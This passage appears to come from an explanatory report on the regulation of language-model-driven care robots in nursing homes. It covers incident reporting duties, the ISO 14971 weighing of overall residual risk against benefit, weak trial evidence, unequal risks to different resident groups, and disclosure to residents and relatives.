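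A manufacturer that reverses an update may also have to report it. In the US, a manufacturer that corrects a device to reduce a health risk must generally tell the FDA within ten working days. In the EU, it must report safety corrections and warn users.

The AI Act has its own system for reporting serious incidents, but for medical devices it covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, because the device rules already cover injuries. If the planner consistently gave worse service to residents with a particular accent, the maker might have to report discrimination even though nobody was hurt.

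None of these duties automatically applies to the language model's supplier. The supplier may see the same fault in several customers' products before any one maker does, so its agreement with each maker should require it to report such faults. These reports would be even more important under the FDA's idea of accepting less certainty before sale in return for more monitoring.

### Weighing the overall risk against the benefit

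After controlling each risk separately, the maker has to judge the overall residual risk, because risks that are acceptable individually can be unacceptable together, and controls can interfere with each other. For example, if a robot alerts staff about a drink, a medicine and a blocked corridor in the same minute, they may miss a fourth alert about a fall.

ISO 14971 requires the maker to choose its method and criteria for judging the overall risk in the risk management plan, before it knows the result. If the overall risk is too high, the maker may weigh it against the benefits, as it may with a single risk. Benefits include better health and better management of patients' care, but a lower wage bill for the nursing home does not count by itself.

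The evidence of benefit is weak. In the 22 studies that Qiu and colleagues reviewed, researchers mostly measured whether people accepted and liked the robots. The upgraded hospital robot mentioned earlier also scored higher for acceptability, with 22.5 out of 30 compared with 15.4. Few researchers measured health with established methods, and those who did usually looked at short-term changes, such as taking part in an activity. In one study, older adults improved at conversational tasks over repeated sessions, but the researchers called this early evidence. Many studies also lacked a strong comparison, so they can't show whether the language model, the robot or the extra attention helped.

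Most of these robots talked to people, so the results provide little evidence about whether fetching drinks prevents dehydration. The maker would have to collect that evidence itself, and a small trial couldn't provide it directly. Suppose the remaining risks added up to ten injuries a year across 1,000 robots, each serving 30 residents. To offset these injuries, the robots would have to prevent one comparable injury a year for every 3,000 residents. At that rate, a year-long trial with 300 residents would prevent an average of 0.1 injuries.

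The trial could measure more common things, such as how much residents drink and how long they wait after pressing a call bell. If residents drank no more and waited just as long, the robot would have little benefit to justify any risk. Better results would support using the robot, though the maker would still have to argue that they lead to better health. The comparison home should spend the same money on something else, such as another care assistant.

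The people who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit. A robot that quickly brings tea to residents who speak clearly and swallow normally is more likely to misunderstand a resident with slurred speech and a swallowing problem, and to bring them a drink that is dangerous for them. Visitors and night staff share the corridors with the robot but may gain little from it. The maker should therefore judge risk and benefit for each group as well as overall, and exclude a group from the intended use if the robot harms that group more than it helps. The maker must then check that excluded residents don't get less care because staff have come to rely on the robot.

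ISO 14971 also requires makers to disclose significant residual risks in the documents that come with the device. For the example robot, the documents should cover the information the planner lacks, the groups for which it works less well, and the hazards that depend on staff noticing a mistake. A nursing home should also know which version it is using, which the association that offered Tessa did not. If the maker has an authorised change plan, the FDA recommends that the maker say so in the labelling and explain how users will learn about updates.

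Residents and relatives need a shorter explanation before the robot enters the room. It should cover what the robot may bring, what it records, how to stop it, and how to refuse it without losing any care. A resident's daughter would learn more from being told "The robot has no information on whether your mother can swallow safely, so please ask a nurse before giving her a drink" than from a page of percentages.
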